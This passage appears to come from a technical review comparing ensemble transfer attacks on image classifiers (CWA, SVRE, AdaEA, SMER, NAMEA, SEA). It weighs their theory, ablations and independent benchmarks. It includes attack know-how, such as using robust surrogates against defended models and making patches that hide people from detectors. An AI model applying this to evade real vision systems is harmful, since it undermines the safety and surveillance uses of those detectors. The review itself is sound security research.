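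If an attack has not converged, aligned gradients are not evidence of closeness. When the gradients' lengths stay fixed, any increase in their dot products comes with an equal increase in the omitted term, so the full bound doesn't change. Once the attack has converged, the dot products add up to zero or less, and their sum can reach zero only if every gradient is zero.

CWA normally stops after ten steps, and its developers' measurements suggest that the surrogates' gradients have not cancelled by then. The average cosine between the gradients was 0.193 on CWA's images and 0.185 on MI-FGSM's. These averages probably include each network's cosine of 1 with itself. If so, the average cosine between different surrogates' gradients is about 0.03 for CWA and 0.02 for MI-FGSM, which is still positive but means the gradients are close to perpendicular.

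CWA also departs from the theorem by encouraging large cosines between the surrogates' gradients instead of large dot products. Chen and colleagues made the change because maximising dot products can make the gradients explode, which would be incompatible with the flatness half. An objective that makes gradients explode also doesn't measure closeness, because gradients shrink near an optimum. The cosine ignores length, so if two surrogates' gradients cancel, their cosine is −1 however short they are.

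The two bounds also conflict. Halving the curvature of every surrogate quadruples $M$, so a flatter loss weakens the bound on distance. The distance is $H_k^{-1} g_k$, so it depends on the curvature, which makes it hard to defend the assumption that the two are unrelated. The theory is best read as the source of the idea. A simpler reason to expect aligned gradients to help is that a step that works against all the surrogates is more likely to work against an unseen network.

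#### From surrogates to victims

The average in the first bound covers all classifiers, but the attack has only its surrogates. To generalize from the surrogates, Chen and colleagues assume that the classifiers' optima follow a normal distribution and that the surrogates are a random sample of the classifiers. If the surrogates' optima are much more tightly clustered for one adversarial image than for another, a standard statistical test then implies that the victims' optima are too. With six surrogates, one variance must be about five times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

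Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, object to treating surrogates and victims as one population. A ResNet-50 and a vision transformer differ in design and training, so the average loss over ResNets may be a poor guide to the loss on transformers. Their bound on an attack's expected failure against victims depends on how poorly the image fools the surrogates, how sharp the loss is around the image, and how much the victims differ from the surrogates. The bound gives some theoretical support to CWA's pursuit of flatness, but it also suggests that flatness can't make up for a poor choice of surrogates.

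### The three stages of a step

Each step of CWA starts by moving a copy of the image a short way backwards, to make it less adversarial for the fused model:

$$\tilde x_0 = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t - r \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J_{logit}(x_t, y))\}$$

The copy then takes one forward step on each surrogate in turn. The attack divides each gradient by its length and adds it to an inner running sum $\tilde G$, which carries over from one outer step to the next:

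$$\tilde G \leftarrow \mu \tilde G + \frac{\nabla_x J_k(\tilde x_{k-1}, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J_k(\tilde x_{k-1}, y) \rVert_2}, \qquad \tilde x_k = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\tilde x_{k-1} + \beta \tilde G\}$$

Finally, the attack adds the copy's total movement to an outer running sum and takes one step on the real image:

$$G_{t+1} = \mu G_t + (\tilde x_K - x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(G_{t+1})\}$$

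With the usual budget of 16 pixel levels, the reverse step $r$ is about 1.07 levels and the outer step $\alpha$ is 3.2. The inner step $\beta$ is 50, and the decay factor $\mu$ is 1.

#### What the reverse step does

The reverse step comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, a method for training networks that lowers the highest loss in the neighbourhood of the current weights. For an attack, the worst nearby image is the one that is least adversarial. If $g$ is the gradient of $J$, a first-order approximation gives

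$$J(x - r \cdot \text{sign}(g)) \approx J(x) - r \lVert g \rVert_1$$

Raising the loss at the backed-off image therefore favours images with a high loss and a gentle slope. This penalises the slope at the current image, whereas the theorem involves curvature. Chen and colleagues avoid working on curvature directly because that would require third derivatives.

The approximation changes when the forward step uses a single surrogate's loss, as in the full attack. If $s$ is the sign of the fused gradient, the loss at the backed-off image is about $J_k(x) - r\, g_k \cdot s$. The penalty then applies to surrogate $k$'s slope only in the direction that the surrogates share, so the slope can stay steep in other directions. The penalty also discourages agreement between surrogate $k$'s gradient and the shared direction, while the other half of the attack is meant to encourage roughly that agreement.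 Zheng and colleagues' attack avoids the shared step by computing a separate reverse perturbation for each surrogate.

### Why successive steps favour aligned gradients

Chen and colleagues call the forward half the cosine similarity encourager, although nothing in it computes a cosine. The effect comes from taking the steps one after another. Leaving out the normalisation and momentum for simplicity, suppose the copy takes a step of $\beta g_1$ on surrogate 1. Surrogate 2's gradient at the new point is approximately

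$$g_2 + \beta\, (\nabla^2 J_2)\, g_1$$

where $\nabla^2 J_2$ is the Hessian of $J_2$. After a second step, the total movement is $\beta(g_1 + g_2) + \beta^2 (\nabla^2 J_2)\, g_1$. Going through the surrogates in the opposite order swaps their roles in the last term. Averaged over both orders, the movement is

$$\beta (g_1 + g_2) + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\big[(\nabla^2 J_2)\, g_1 + (\nabla^2 J_1)\, g_2\big] = \beta (g_1 + g_2) + \frac{\beta^2}{2} \nabla_x (g_1 \cdot g_2)$$

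The first part is the ordinary attack on the summed loss. The second part moves the image towards places where the two gradients have a larger dot product. An attack that computes both gradients at the same point lacks this second part.

Suppose the image has two pixel values, $u$ and $v$, both starting at zero, and the losses are $J_1 = u$ and $J_2 = v + uv$. The gradients at the start are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are perpendicular. With $\beta = 0.2$, the results are:

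| Order of the steps | Final position |
|---|---|
| Both at once | (0.20, 0.20) |
| Surrogate 1, then surrogate 2 | (0.20, 0.24) |
| Surrogate 2, then surrogate 1 | (0.20, 0.20) |

The dot product of the gradients is equal to $v$. On average, the successive steps raise $v$ by an extra 0.02, which is $\beta^2/2$.

The effect doesn't depend on the rest of CWA. The sequential attack that Zhang and colleagues tested also computes each gradient after a step on another surrogate, so it favors gradient alignment in a similar way.

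With normalised gradients, the extra term favours a larger cosine instead of a larger dot product, provided the correction for each gradient's own direction is small enough to ignore. Chen and colleagues plotted this correction as a heat map and found its entries close to zero. That is weak evidence that it can be ignored, because a matrix with 150,528 rows can have tiny entries and still have a large effect in one direction. Their measured cosines are better evidence, because the correction is small when gradients are nearly perpendicular.

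The derivation also assumes a random order of surrogates, but the printed algorithm uses a fixed one. With a fixed order, the extra term reflects only how earlier surrogates' steps change later surrogates' gradients.

The size of the inner step is a more serious problem, because the proof requires $\beta$ to approach zero. A gradient of length 1 with 150,528 entries has a typical entry of about 0.0026. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as the other two step sizes imply, a step of 50 changes a typical pixel by about 33 levels before clipping, twice the budget. The approximation can't be accurate over that distance. Chen and colleagues found that success rose as they increased $\beta$ and later levelled off or fell. They attribute the rise to the greater weight on alignment, but such a large step also moves the copy to the edge of the budget, so later gradients are computed ahead of the current image,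 much as in SVRE.

### Results on 31 victims

The main experiment used 1,000 images from the 2017 contest and six surrogates. Four were standard ResNets, and two were adversarially trained: a ResNet-50 and XCiT-S12, a type of transformer. The 31 victims were 16 standard networks, eight adversarially trained ones and seven with other defences, such as compressing or cleaning the image before classifying it. All the attacks below were untargeted and used momentum, ten outer steps and a budget of 16/255. Averaging the rates published by Chen and colleagues over each group gives:

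| Attack | Standard | Adversarially trained | Otherwise defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM with logit fusion | 82.1% | 37.2% | 87.2% |
| SVRE | 88.6% | 43.4% | 94.6% |
| Flatness half only | 88.2% | 43.4% | 93.8% |
| Sequential half only | 96.1% | 74.7% | 96.6% |
| CWA | 96.1% | 75.1% | 96.5% |

CWA doubles the success rate against adversarially trained victims. The true improvement is probably larger, because the experiment's description doesn't mention removing images that a victim already misclassifies. I-FGSM's success rate against these eight networks rose only from 25.8% to 29.8% when the budget increased from 4/255 to 16/255, so the networks probably misclassified most of those images before the attack.

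Six of the other seven defences protect a ResNet-50, and one of the surrogates is a standard ResNet-50. If these are the same network, the rates for those six defences measure whether the perturbation survives the defence more than whether it transfers.

Nearly all of CWA's gain comes from the sequential half. Over all 31 victims, that half alone has an average success rate of 90.7%, compared with 90.8% for the whole attack. It does at least as well as the whole attack on 15 victims, including VGG-16 (99.6% against 99.5%), the transformer Swin-S (88.6% against 87.6%), the vision transformer ViT-B/16 (89.6% for both) and DiffPure (93.3% against 93.1%), a defence that cleans images with a generative model. Combining the halves adds less than a tenth of a percentage point on average, although Chen and colleagues say that it improves success further.

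The reverse step can also lower the success rate. With a budget of 4/255, the sequential half alone did better than the whole attack on all 16 standard victims, with an average success rate of 61.7% compared with 59.1%. In a test without MI-FGSM's momentum, adding the reverse step lowered average success on standard victims from 89.7% to 85.2%, though it raised success on adversarially trained ones from 73.6% to 76.5%. When the flatness half is the only addition to MI-FGSM, it raises success by about six percentage points in every group.

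Chen and colleagues also checked for flatness and closeness. They continued the attack on four adversarially trained networks to find a nearby optimum for each, then plotted the loss along the line towards it. CWA's images had flatter loss around them than MI-FGSM's and were closer to the optima. These results fit their account, but an image that already fools a network will usually need less change to reach that network's optimum, so closeness may be a result of good transfer rather than its cause.

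CWA's images also raised the average cosine similarity between the surrogates' and victims' gradients by a third, from 0.024 to 0.032, though both values are very low.

### Does the gain depend on robust surrogates?

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the four standard ResNets as surrogates, which removes both adversarially trained ones. The averages were:

| Attack | Standard | Adversarially trained | Otherwise defended |
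|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM with logit fusion | 80.1% | 34.8% | 88.2% |
| SVRE | 87.7% | 37.0% | 92.8% |
| Flatness half only | 87.2% | 36.6% | 91.2% |
| Sequential half only | 86.9% | 36.8% | 86.8% |
| CWA | 86.4% | 36.7% | 86.0% |

CWA's gain over MI-FGSM on adversarially trained victims falls from 37.9 points to 1.9. Against standard victims it still gains about six points, but SVRE and the flatness half of CWA gain slightly more. Against the other defences CWA does worse than MI-FGSM on average, entirely because of NRP, a network that cleans images. Against NRP, CWA succeeds on 38.6% of images and MI-FGSM on 77.0%.

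Without the robust surrogates, CWA also does worse than MI-FGSM on all three standard transformers: 46.6% against 52.9% on ViT-B/16, 58.2% against 60.3% on Swin-S, and 54.5% against 61.6% on MaxViT-T. With them, it beat MI-FGSM by 20 to 30 points on each. One of the two surrogates removed was the only transformer in the set, so the experiment doesn't show whether CWA lost its lead because it lacked a robust surrogate or because it lacked a transformer. Wang and colleagues found that ensemble attacks in general transfer less consistently to transformers than to convolutional networks.

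Another run used the four undefended networks from the hold-out tests by Dong and colleagues as surrogates. CWA beat MI-FGSM by 10.2 points on standard victims (84.3% to 74.2%), but by only 2.3 points on adversarially trained ones. CWA therefore doesn't need a robust surrogate to improve on MI-FGSM against standard victims, but it apparently needs one for a large improvement against adversarially trained victims.

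SSA is an attack that randomly alters the image's frequencies before each gradient calculation. In the ResNet run, it did about as well alone as with CWA on standard victims (94.5% against 94.6%) and better alone on adversarially trained ones (49.2% against 44.9%). Chen and colleagues still conclude from this run that CWA generalises well even with similar surrogates, citing its combination with SSA.

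#### Why robust surrogates matter so much

Adding the two robust surrogates raised the success rate of plain MI-FGSM on adversarially trained victims by only 2.4 points, while it raised that of CWA by 38. Logit fusion evidently makes little use of the robust surrogates. Chen and colleagues suggest that the other surrogates outweigh the one that resembles the victim, and that CWA prevents this by attacking a weakness common to all the surrogates.

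Normalising the gradients would also prevent this. Adversarial training makes a network's loss change slowly as the pixels change, so its gradient is small. Suppose four standard surrogates have gradients of length 1, two robust ones have gradients of length 0.1, and all six gradients are perpendicular. Their plain sum has a cosine similarity of 0.50 with each standard gradient but only 0.05 with each robust one. If the attack first rescales every gradient to length 1, the cosine similarity is 0.41 with all six. Rescaling therefore makes the step about eight times better aligned with the robust surrogates, while reducing its alignment with the standard ones by less than a fifth.

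This explanation fits the results better than alignment does. The gain is huge when the surrogates' gradients probably differ a lot in length and small when all the surrogates are standard networks, while the measured increase in the cosines between surrogates is tiny. The explanation would also mean that CWA partly resembles the weighting methods, because dividing each gradient by its length gives shorter gradients more weight. A direct test would keep the normalisation but remove the successive steps, by computing all six gradients at the same image, rescaling them to equal length and averaging them. The published ablations don't include this test.

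The choice of a robust surrogate may also matter. CWA gained the most over MI-FGSM, 52 and 55 points, on two larger XCiT networks that were adversarially trained. But it also gained 34 and 37 points on two adversarially trained Inception-type networks, which no surrogate closely resembles in design. A robust surrogate therefore seems to help considerably even against victims of a different design, and more when the designs match.

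### Object detectors

Chen and colleagues also tested CWA on object detectors, which locate and name the objects in an image. They used YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 as surrogates to make a universal patch, a square that the attacker pastes onto people in any photograph to hide them from the detector. Mean average precision measures how well a detector finds objects, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

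| Patch made with | Average over all eight detectors | Average over the six unseen detectors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 only | 51.34 | 54.9 |
| YOLOv5 only | 36.10 | 41.1 |
| Both, loss fusion | 31.48 | 37.4 |
| Both, CWA | 9.85 | 12.4 |

The figures usually quoted, 9.85 and 31.48, include the two surrogates, but the gap is slightly larger on the six unseen detectors alone. CWA's patch was more effective than the other methods' patches on every detector. It was least effective against SSD, which is not in the YOLO family. It reduced SSD's precision to 25.56, compared with 35.04 for loss fusion.

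CWA's patch beat the single-surrogate patches even on the surrogates they were made for. It reduced YOLOv5's score to 2.06, while a patch made only for YOLOv5 reduced it to 7.98. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that CWA's patch also transfers better between images, since they made it on one set of images and tested it on another.

The CWA paper suggests that loss fusion relied almost entirely on YOLOv5, based on how closely the fused patch resembles the one made for YOLOv5 alone. The precision figures, where lower means a stronger attack, don't fit that explanation well. The fused patch did better on YOLOv3 than the patch made for YOLOv3 alone (8.08 against 12.35) and much worse on YOLOv5 than the patch made for YOLOv5 (19.21 against 7.98). Some imbalance is still likely, because the two detectors' losses differed greatly in scale in the tests by Cai and colleagues, and CWA's normalisation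 would correct for such a difference. Loss fusion with weights that correct for scale would have been a harder baseline to beat.

### Cost and step size

CWA needs two gradient calculations per surrogate in each outer step, one for the reverse step and one for the forward steps. With six surrogates and ten outer steps, that makes 120 calculations, compared with 60 for MI-FGSM. Chen and colleagues measured running times of 1.8 seconds for CWA and 0.8 seconds for MI-FGSM. The sequential half alone provides almost all of CWA's gain, but needs only 60 calculations and took 1.0 second.

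CWA's extra computation doesn't appear to explain its results. In a comparison that varied the number of outer steps, CWA beat the other attacks at every setting. CWA with five steps also beat MI-FGSM with ten, which uses the same number of gradient calculations.

The comparison with SVRE is less reliable. Chen and colleagues report that SVRE uses 30 gradient calculations per surrogate, or three per outer step. Xiong and colleagues, who developed SVRE, recommend four inner steps for every surrogate, which would require nine gradient calculations per surrogate in each outer step. Either the count is wrong or SVRE ran with a much shorter inner loop. The shorter loop seems more likely, because SVRE's running time of 3.0 seconds was less than four times MI-FGSM's.

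The outer step size may also favour CWA, which uses 3.2 levels, twice MI-FGSM's usual 1.6. When Chen and colleagues varied this setting, CWA's success fell sharply for steps smaller than 0.01 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, or about 2.6 levels, which is larger than MI-FGSM's usual step. They attribute the drop to the reverse step outweighing the outer one, but the reverse step is only 0.004, or about 1 level. More likely, ten short steps leave too little room to correct an early mistake. MI-FGSM has the same limitation, so running it with steps of 3.2 levels would show how much of CWA's lead comes from the larger step.

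## How much do the methods differ under equal conditions?

Most of the gains reported so far come from the methods' own developers, who chose the surrogates, victims and settings. Most of those gains disappear in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which runs several of the methods under the same conditions. Two other recent comparisons still find sizeable gains.

### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues made each image on four convolutional networks: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3. The victims were four transformers and five defences. One defence is an adversarially trained network, one classifies many noisy copies of the image, and the other three clean the image first. The test used 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and ten iterations, with MI-FGSM as the underlying attack unless a method brings its own update rule. Averaging the published rates over each group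 gives:

| Attack | The four surrogates | Four transformers | Five defences | All nine unseen victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.7% | 54.4% | 50.4% | 52.2% |
| AdaEA | 99.6% | 54.1% | 51.5% | 52.6% |
| SMER | 96.0% | 55.3% | 48.7% | 51.7% |
| SVRE | 99.6% | 54.2% | 49.2% | 51.4% |
| CWA | 96.8% | 39.7% | 46.0% | 43.2% |

On the unseen victims, the four attacks other than CWA are within 1.2 points of each other. With 1,000 images, a single rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the benchmark can't rank them.

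In Wang and colleagues' figures, only AdaEA outperforms equal-weight averaging, by 0.4 points. This doesn't support their conclusion that equal-weight averaging is suboptimal and that all four of the newer methods outperform it.

The benchmark cites only the 2016 paper by Liu and colleagues for its baseline, so it is unclear which kind of averaging the baseline used. If it was probability fusion, logit fusion would probably have scored several points higher, ahead of all the newer methods.

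The benchmark can't show how the methods differ on convolutional victims, because the four undefended convolutional networks it tests are the surrogates themselves. Success rates near 100% on these networks show only that the attack works on models whose weights were used to create it. Among the transformers, the success rate of plain averaging ranges from 32.2% on ViT to 67.5% on Visformer, a much larger difference than that between most of the methods.

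Some defences also hide differences between the methods. Against the adversarially trained network, all five attacks score between 43.0% and 43.9%, but I-FGSM on a single ResNet-50, a very weak attack, scores 39.7%. The network probably misclassified most of the images counted as successes before anyone altered them. The scores differ more against HGD, which cleans the image: AdaEA reaches 66.3%, plain averaging 63.0%, SVRE 58.6% and CWA 42.7%.

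CWA falls behind plain averaging by 8 to 18 points on each transformer. Its developers found a smaller deficit on transformers when all their surrogates were ordinary ResNets. The benchmark also has no adversarially trained surrogate, so it tests CWA in its least favourable setting. The benchmark's version of CWA may also have a problem, because it fooled ResNet-50, one of its surrogates, on only 87.1% of images, while every other attack in the table reached at least 96%.

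The targeted results are harder to use. After 300 iterations, plain averaging made the four transformers predict the chosen label on 0.6% of images, SVRE on 3.9% and AdaEA on almost none. But AdaEA also succeeded on only 0.5% of images against VGG-16 and 5.1% against MobileNet-v2, and SVRE on 9.2% against ResNet-50. If these networks were again the surrogates, the attacks mostly failed even on the models used to create them. The benchmark has no targeted results for CWA or SMER.

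#### Changing the surrogates instead

In the same benchmark, changing the surrogates makes a larger difference than changing how the attack merges them. MBA fine-tunes a surrogate once, samples several variants of it, and attacks their average loss. It reaches 63.0% on the nine unseen victims, almost 11 points more than plain averaging. DRA fine-tunes a single ResNet-50 so that its gradients follow the distribution of the training images, and reaches 82.2% on the same victims.

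One surrogate fine-tuned in this way therefore beat four ordinary ones by 30 points. Wang and colleagues warn against using such comparisons to pick a single winner, because the techniques can be combined. The benchmark did not include a test that averaged the logits of four such fine-tuned networks.

The rankings in *BlackboxBench* suggest the same conclusion. *BlackboxBench* compares 30 transfer attacks from 2017 to 2023 on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, and neither its best untargeted attack nor its best targeted one is a rule for merging different surrogates. The best untargeted attack, SIA, transforms the image before each gradient calculation. The best targeted attack is a Bayesian one that appears to be the same idea as MBA.

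### Two comparisons by developers of newer methods

Researchers who propose a new attack usually run the older ones as baselines. They have much less reason to favor one baseline over another than to favor their own attack, so their baseline results are a useful second source for comparing the older methods.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on four convolutional surrogates, using MI-FGSM with ten iterations and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Their baseline was logit fusion, and they kept only images that every model classified correctly.

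| Attack | Two convolutional victims | Two transformers | Four defences | All eight | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit fusion | 90.5% | 53.4% | 73.4% | 72.6% | 5.4 min |
| AdaEA | 91.2% | 55.1% | 74.6% | 73.8% | 88.7 min |
| CWA | 94.9% | 51.9% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 9.1 min |
| SVRE | 94.5% | 63.6% | 80.5% | 79.8% | 36.8 min |
| SMER | 95.4% | 63.2% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 92.9 min |

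SVRE and SMER gain more than seven points here, and about ten on the transformers. In the benchmark they gained almost nothing on transformers, with the same budget, number of iterations and underlying attack. A lucky choice of surrogates doesn't explain the gains, because SVRE gained 11.2 points and SMER 10.8 in a second experiment by Yang and colleagues with a different set of four. The remaining possible explanations for the discrepancy are the benchmark's particular surrogates and victims, or a difference in the code. Running both programs on the same four networks would show which is correct.

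#### Surrogates from both families

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the two small transformers and two convolutional networks from the main AdaEA tests as surrogates. It tests attacks on nine transformers and eight convolutional networks, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Its baseline, like the benchmark's, is an average credited to the 2016 paper.

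| Attack | MI-FGSM: transformers | MI-FGSM: convolutional | With random resizing: transformers | With random resizing: convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 39.3% | 46.3% | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| SVRE | 37.1% | 51.5% | 55.8% | 70.4% |
| AdaEA | 44.3% | 50.9% | 54.8% | 63.9% |
| CWA | 40.3% | 44.3% | 61.4% | 70.3% |
| SMER | 48.4% | 54.3% | 72.1% | 78.5% |
| NAMEA (their own) | 58.7% | 63.2% | 77.5% | 83.7% |

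(The published average for AdaEA on convolutional victims with MI-FGSM is 47.6%, which doesn't match the eight rates beside it. Those average 50.9%.)

SMER is again the best of the older methods. SVRE helps on convolutional victims and, with MI-FGSM, slightly hurts on transformers.

CWA's results vary between studies. In Yang and colleagues' test with only convolutional surrogates, it gained on convolutional victims and lost on transformers. With I-FGSM and the mixed surrogates, it gained 10.2 points on transformers and lost 6.3 on convolutional networks. Normalisation could explain this reversal, as well as CWA's success with robust surrogates. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that transformers, like robust models, pass back relatively small gradients, so rescaling would give transformers more weight than they have in a plain average.

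#### How NAMEA merges the two families

Zou and colleagues based their method, NAMEA, on an experiment in which they masked the regions of 1,000 images that mattered most to a ResNet-18. Accuracy fell by up to 30% on other convolutional networks but by no more than 10% on transformers, so the regions one family ignores may be the ones the other relies on.

Each of the ten outer steps runs two inner loops of 16 steps on temporary copies of the image, drawing the surrogates at random so that each one appears at least once in every four steps. The first loop is an ordinary attack on one surrogate at a time. In the second, the attack computes an attention map for the current surrogate with Grad-CAM, a standard tool for locating the pixels behind a prediction, and covers every region scoring 0.6 or more with random noise. The gradient then has to come from the parts of the picture that the surrogate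 normally neglects. The two results combine as

$$g = g_{train} + g_{test} \odot (1 - M)$$

where $M$ is 1 in the attention area and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The full first gradient stays, and the second adds to it only outside the attention area.

This formula doesn't sort the surrogates into families. As printed, the equations also don't sum the gradients within a loop, so $g_{train}$ and $g_{test}$ both come from the last surrogate drawn, and the earlier ones matter only because of where they moved the copies. Merging across families would then depend mostly on momentum and the path the copies take.

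NAMEA's lead over SMER averages 9.6 points across the underlying attacks. Leaving out the noise-covered loop lowers performance by 9.2 points, so that loop appears to account for nearly all of the lead. The loop also doubles the number of gradient calculations. To check whether the extra calculations explained the gain, Zou and colleagues gave the loop randomly shuffled and rotated images instead of masked ones. The masked version still did better, which is reasonable evidence that the choice of region matters. NAMEA is slow, taking 0.91 seconds per image, compared with 0.03 for plain averaging and 0.70 for SMER.

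### More surrogates or better fusion?

Yang and colleagues call their random sampling of surrogates the Selective Ensemble Attack, or SEA. It is plain logit fusion with a fresh draw of $m$ surrogates from a pool of $s$ at every step, so the cost per step depends on $m$ alone. Over $T$ iterations, the expected number of different surrogates that take part is

$$s\Big[1 - \Big(\frac{s-m}{s}\Big)^T\Big]$$

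which is 17.9 for four out of twenty and ten iterations.

With momentum, the running sum at the last step contains 40 surrogate contributions at full weight, about two from each member of the pool. Because the draws are uneven, the formula for unequal weights gives an effective number of about 14 surrogates, compared with four for an attack on a fixed set of four.

SEA reached 88.4% in 5.9 minutes, compared with 80.4% in 92.9 minutes for SMER. Averaging all twenty surrogates at every step did even better and would take roughly 27 minutes. That is less time than SVRE needed with four surrogates, though the full pool may not fit in the same memory.

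Success on ViT-B, a transformer, rose from 54.7% with four fixed networks to 77.3% with SEA and 85.5% with all twenty networks in the pool. All twenty are convolutional, so the pool can't have helped by containing a close relative of ViT-B.

Drawing a subset of the surrogates helps much less when the pool is small. Drawing three of four at each step scored 45.2% on average, the same as using all four, and saved less than a minute. The method of drawing also matters little. With two surrogates per step from the pool of twenty, random drawing scored 83.5%, a version that learned which surrogates to pick scored 83.0%, and drawing without repeats scored 85.5%.

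SVRE and SMER had four surrogates while SEA had access to twenty, so the comparison isn't quite even. But for someone who already has twenty public networks, these figures are a strong reason to use them before trying a more elaborate fusion rule. The approaches can also be combined. When only three of four surrogates could run at a time, random selection raised SVRE from 49.6% to 53.7%.

#### How far does the gain continue?

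Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, a different team from the authors of the 2016 paper, went up to 64 surrogates. Theirs was a targeted attack with a budget of 8/255, 100 images, five target labels and seven victims, including transformers. As the number of surrogates $K$ grew, success followed

$$\text{success rate} = a \log K + C$$

Each doubling therefore adds about the same number of points but requires twice as many additional surrogates as the one before. The success rate has to level off somewhere below 100%. In the untargeted tests by Yang and colleagues, the gains slowed once the pool passed twenty surrogates.

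Results with only a few surrogates varied widely depending on which networks were in the set. This is a reason for caution about every four-surrogate comparison in this section.

The scaling study used only ordinarily trained surrogates, yet adding more of them raised success by more than 20 points against adversarially trained victims and more than 30 against the image-cleaning defence DiffPure. Using more ordinary surrogates can thus provide some of the benefit that CWA got from robust ones.

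Liu and colleagues also argue that plain averaging stops working at this scale. They measured the combined gradient after ten steps of MI-FGSM and of CWA with up to 30 surrogates, and found that MI-FGSM's shrank towards zero. They attribute this to conflict between the surrogates and conclude that optimisation stops. They recommend CWA instead, which four of the five also developed.

A small average gradient is weak evidence that the surrogates conflict, because the average of 30 perpendicular gradients of equal length is also only 18% as long as each of them. A small gradient also doesn't stop MI-FGSM, which keeps only the signs. Directions that carry little information could still weaken the attack, and targeted attacks may suffer more than untargeted ones. But Yang and colleagues got their best result by averaging twenty surrogates.

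### What distorts a comparison

The disagreements above are easier to understand given how far ordinary settings can move a success rate.

The gaps between methods depend on the underlying attack. Across the 17 victim models in Zou et al., SMER beats plain averaging by 8.6 points with MI-FGSM and by 18.7 when the attack also resizes the image at random. With the same change, CWA goes from 0.4 points behind plain averaging to 9.2 ahead. SEA's lead over a fixed set of four surrogates shrinks from 15.8 points with MI-FGSM to 3.3 with SSA, which alters the image's frequencies.

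SEA's lead shrinks with SSA mostly because success rates are already near 100%. With SSA, the four fixed surrogates failed on only 7.4% of images. SEA removed 45% of those failures, compared with 58% of the failures under MI-FGSM, so its relative advantage fell much less than the change in percentage points suggests.

**Iterations and tuning.** In single-surrogate tests on VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues found that I-FGSM scored 36.1% with the usual ten iterations and 51.6% at its best setting, while MI-FGSM rose only from 55.6% to 56.7%. Momentum therefore adds 19.5 points at the default settings but 5.1 when both attacks are tuned. Tuning a new method while leaving the baselines at their defaults can produce a lead of several points even if the underlying idea is no better.

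**Step size.** In the same study, replacing MI-FGSM's constant steps with exponentially shrinking ones raised its success by 4.3 points, but the same schedule lowered the success of PI-FGSM, a related attack, by 8.1 points. CWA's larger outer steps may have helped it in a similar way.

For the same number of steps, the methods need up to nine times as many gradient calculations as logit fusion, so a benchmark that fixes the number of steps doesn't equalise computation. Measured time also depends on the code. Zou and colleagues found that AdaEA took about three times as long as plain averaging, while Yang and colleagues found that it took 16 times as long.

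**Resemblance between surrogate and victim.** Yang and colleagues added a fourth surrogate to three convolutional ones. The attack's success rate on DeiT-B, a transformer, was 63.7% when the fourth surrogate was a ResNet-50 and 93.8% when it was CaiT-S, another transformer. The choice changed the success rate on convolutional victims by less than 1.5 points. *BlackboxBench* reports that adversarial images also transfer better between networks trained with the same strategy.

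Differences in file format and model version also add noise to the comparisons. Wang and colleagues point out that several studies test images stored as decimal numbers rather than as ordinary image files, and that newer versions of the standard ResNet weights are more robust than older ones.

#### An example from one table

Zhang and colleagues compare SVRE with their own full set of tricks on five defences. On average, SVRE reaches 71.0%, the tricks 80.5%, and the two combined 82.2%. The tricks therefore appear to be a better ensemble method than SVRE, by 9.5 points.

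That comparison doesn't include the attack without SVRE or the tricks. The ablation in the same paper does, and its 69.4% can serve as the baseline if both experiments use the same underlying attack. SVRE then adds 1.6 points on its own and 1.7 on top of the tricks, while the tricks add about 11 with or without SVRE, so the gains are nearly additive.

Most of those 11 points don't come from merging surrogates either. The three ensemble tricks (gradient alignment, separate transformations and shuffling) together account for 1.7 points. The rest comes from extra starting points, step schedules and changes to the image's frequencies, which would also work with a single surrogate. Elsewhere the paper reports 58.9% for what appears to be the same attack without tricks. Against that baseline, the improvement would be almost twice as large.

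### Gains and costs side by side

The table gives each method's gain over logit fusion in percentage points. The second column lists the developers' own results, and the next three list independent ones, all with MI-FGSM and averaged over every unseen victim. Yang and colleagues have two figures because they used two sets of surrogates. Zou and colleagues and Wang and colleagues may not have used logit fusion as their baseline, so their columns could overstate the newer methods' gains. Cost is the number of gradient calculations with four surrogates, excluding extra forward passes.

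| Method | Developers' own | Yang and colleagues | Zou and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Cost (logit fusion = 1) | Conditions of the developers' result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | +1.3 | – | – | – | 1 | Four convolutional surrogates |
| Shuffled sequential attack | +5.5 | – | – | – | 1 | Probably 40 updates instead of ten |
| AdaEA | +3.0 | +1.2, +0.6 | +4.8 | +0.4 | 2 | I-FGSM, budget of 8/255, mixed surrogates |
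| SMER | +9.0 on convolutional victims, +9.9 on transformers | +7.8, +10.8 | +8.6 | −0.5 | 4 | MI-FGSM, mixed surrogates |
| SVRE | +9.5 | +7.2, +11.2 | +1.2 | −0.8 | 9 | MI-FGSM, hold-out tests on convolutional networks |
| CWA, with robust surrogates | +14.0 on standard victims, +37.9 on adversarially trained ones | – | – | – | 2 | Six surrogates, two of them adversarially trained |
| CWA, without them | +6.3 on standard victims, +1.9 on adversarially trained ones | +0.6, +1.3 | −0.4 | −9.0 | 2 | Four ResNets |
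| NAMEA | +18.2 | – | – | – | 8 or more | MI-FGSM, budget of 8/255, baseline possibly not logit fusion |
| SEA, four of twenty surrogates | +15.8 | – | – | – | 1 | MI-FGSM, compared with a fixed four |
| Logit fusion of all twenty | +20.6 | – | – | – | 5 | The same test as SEA |
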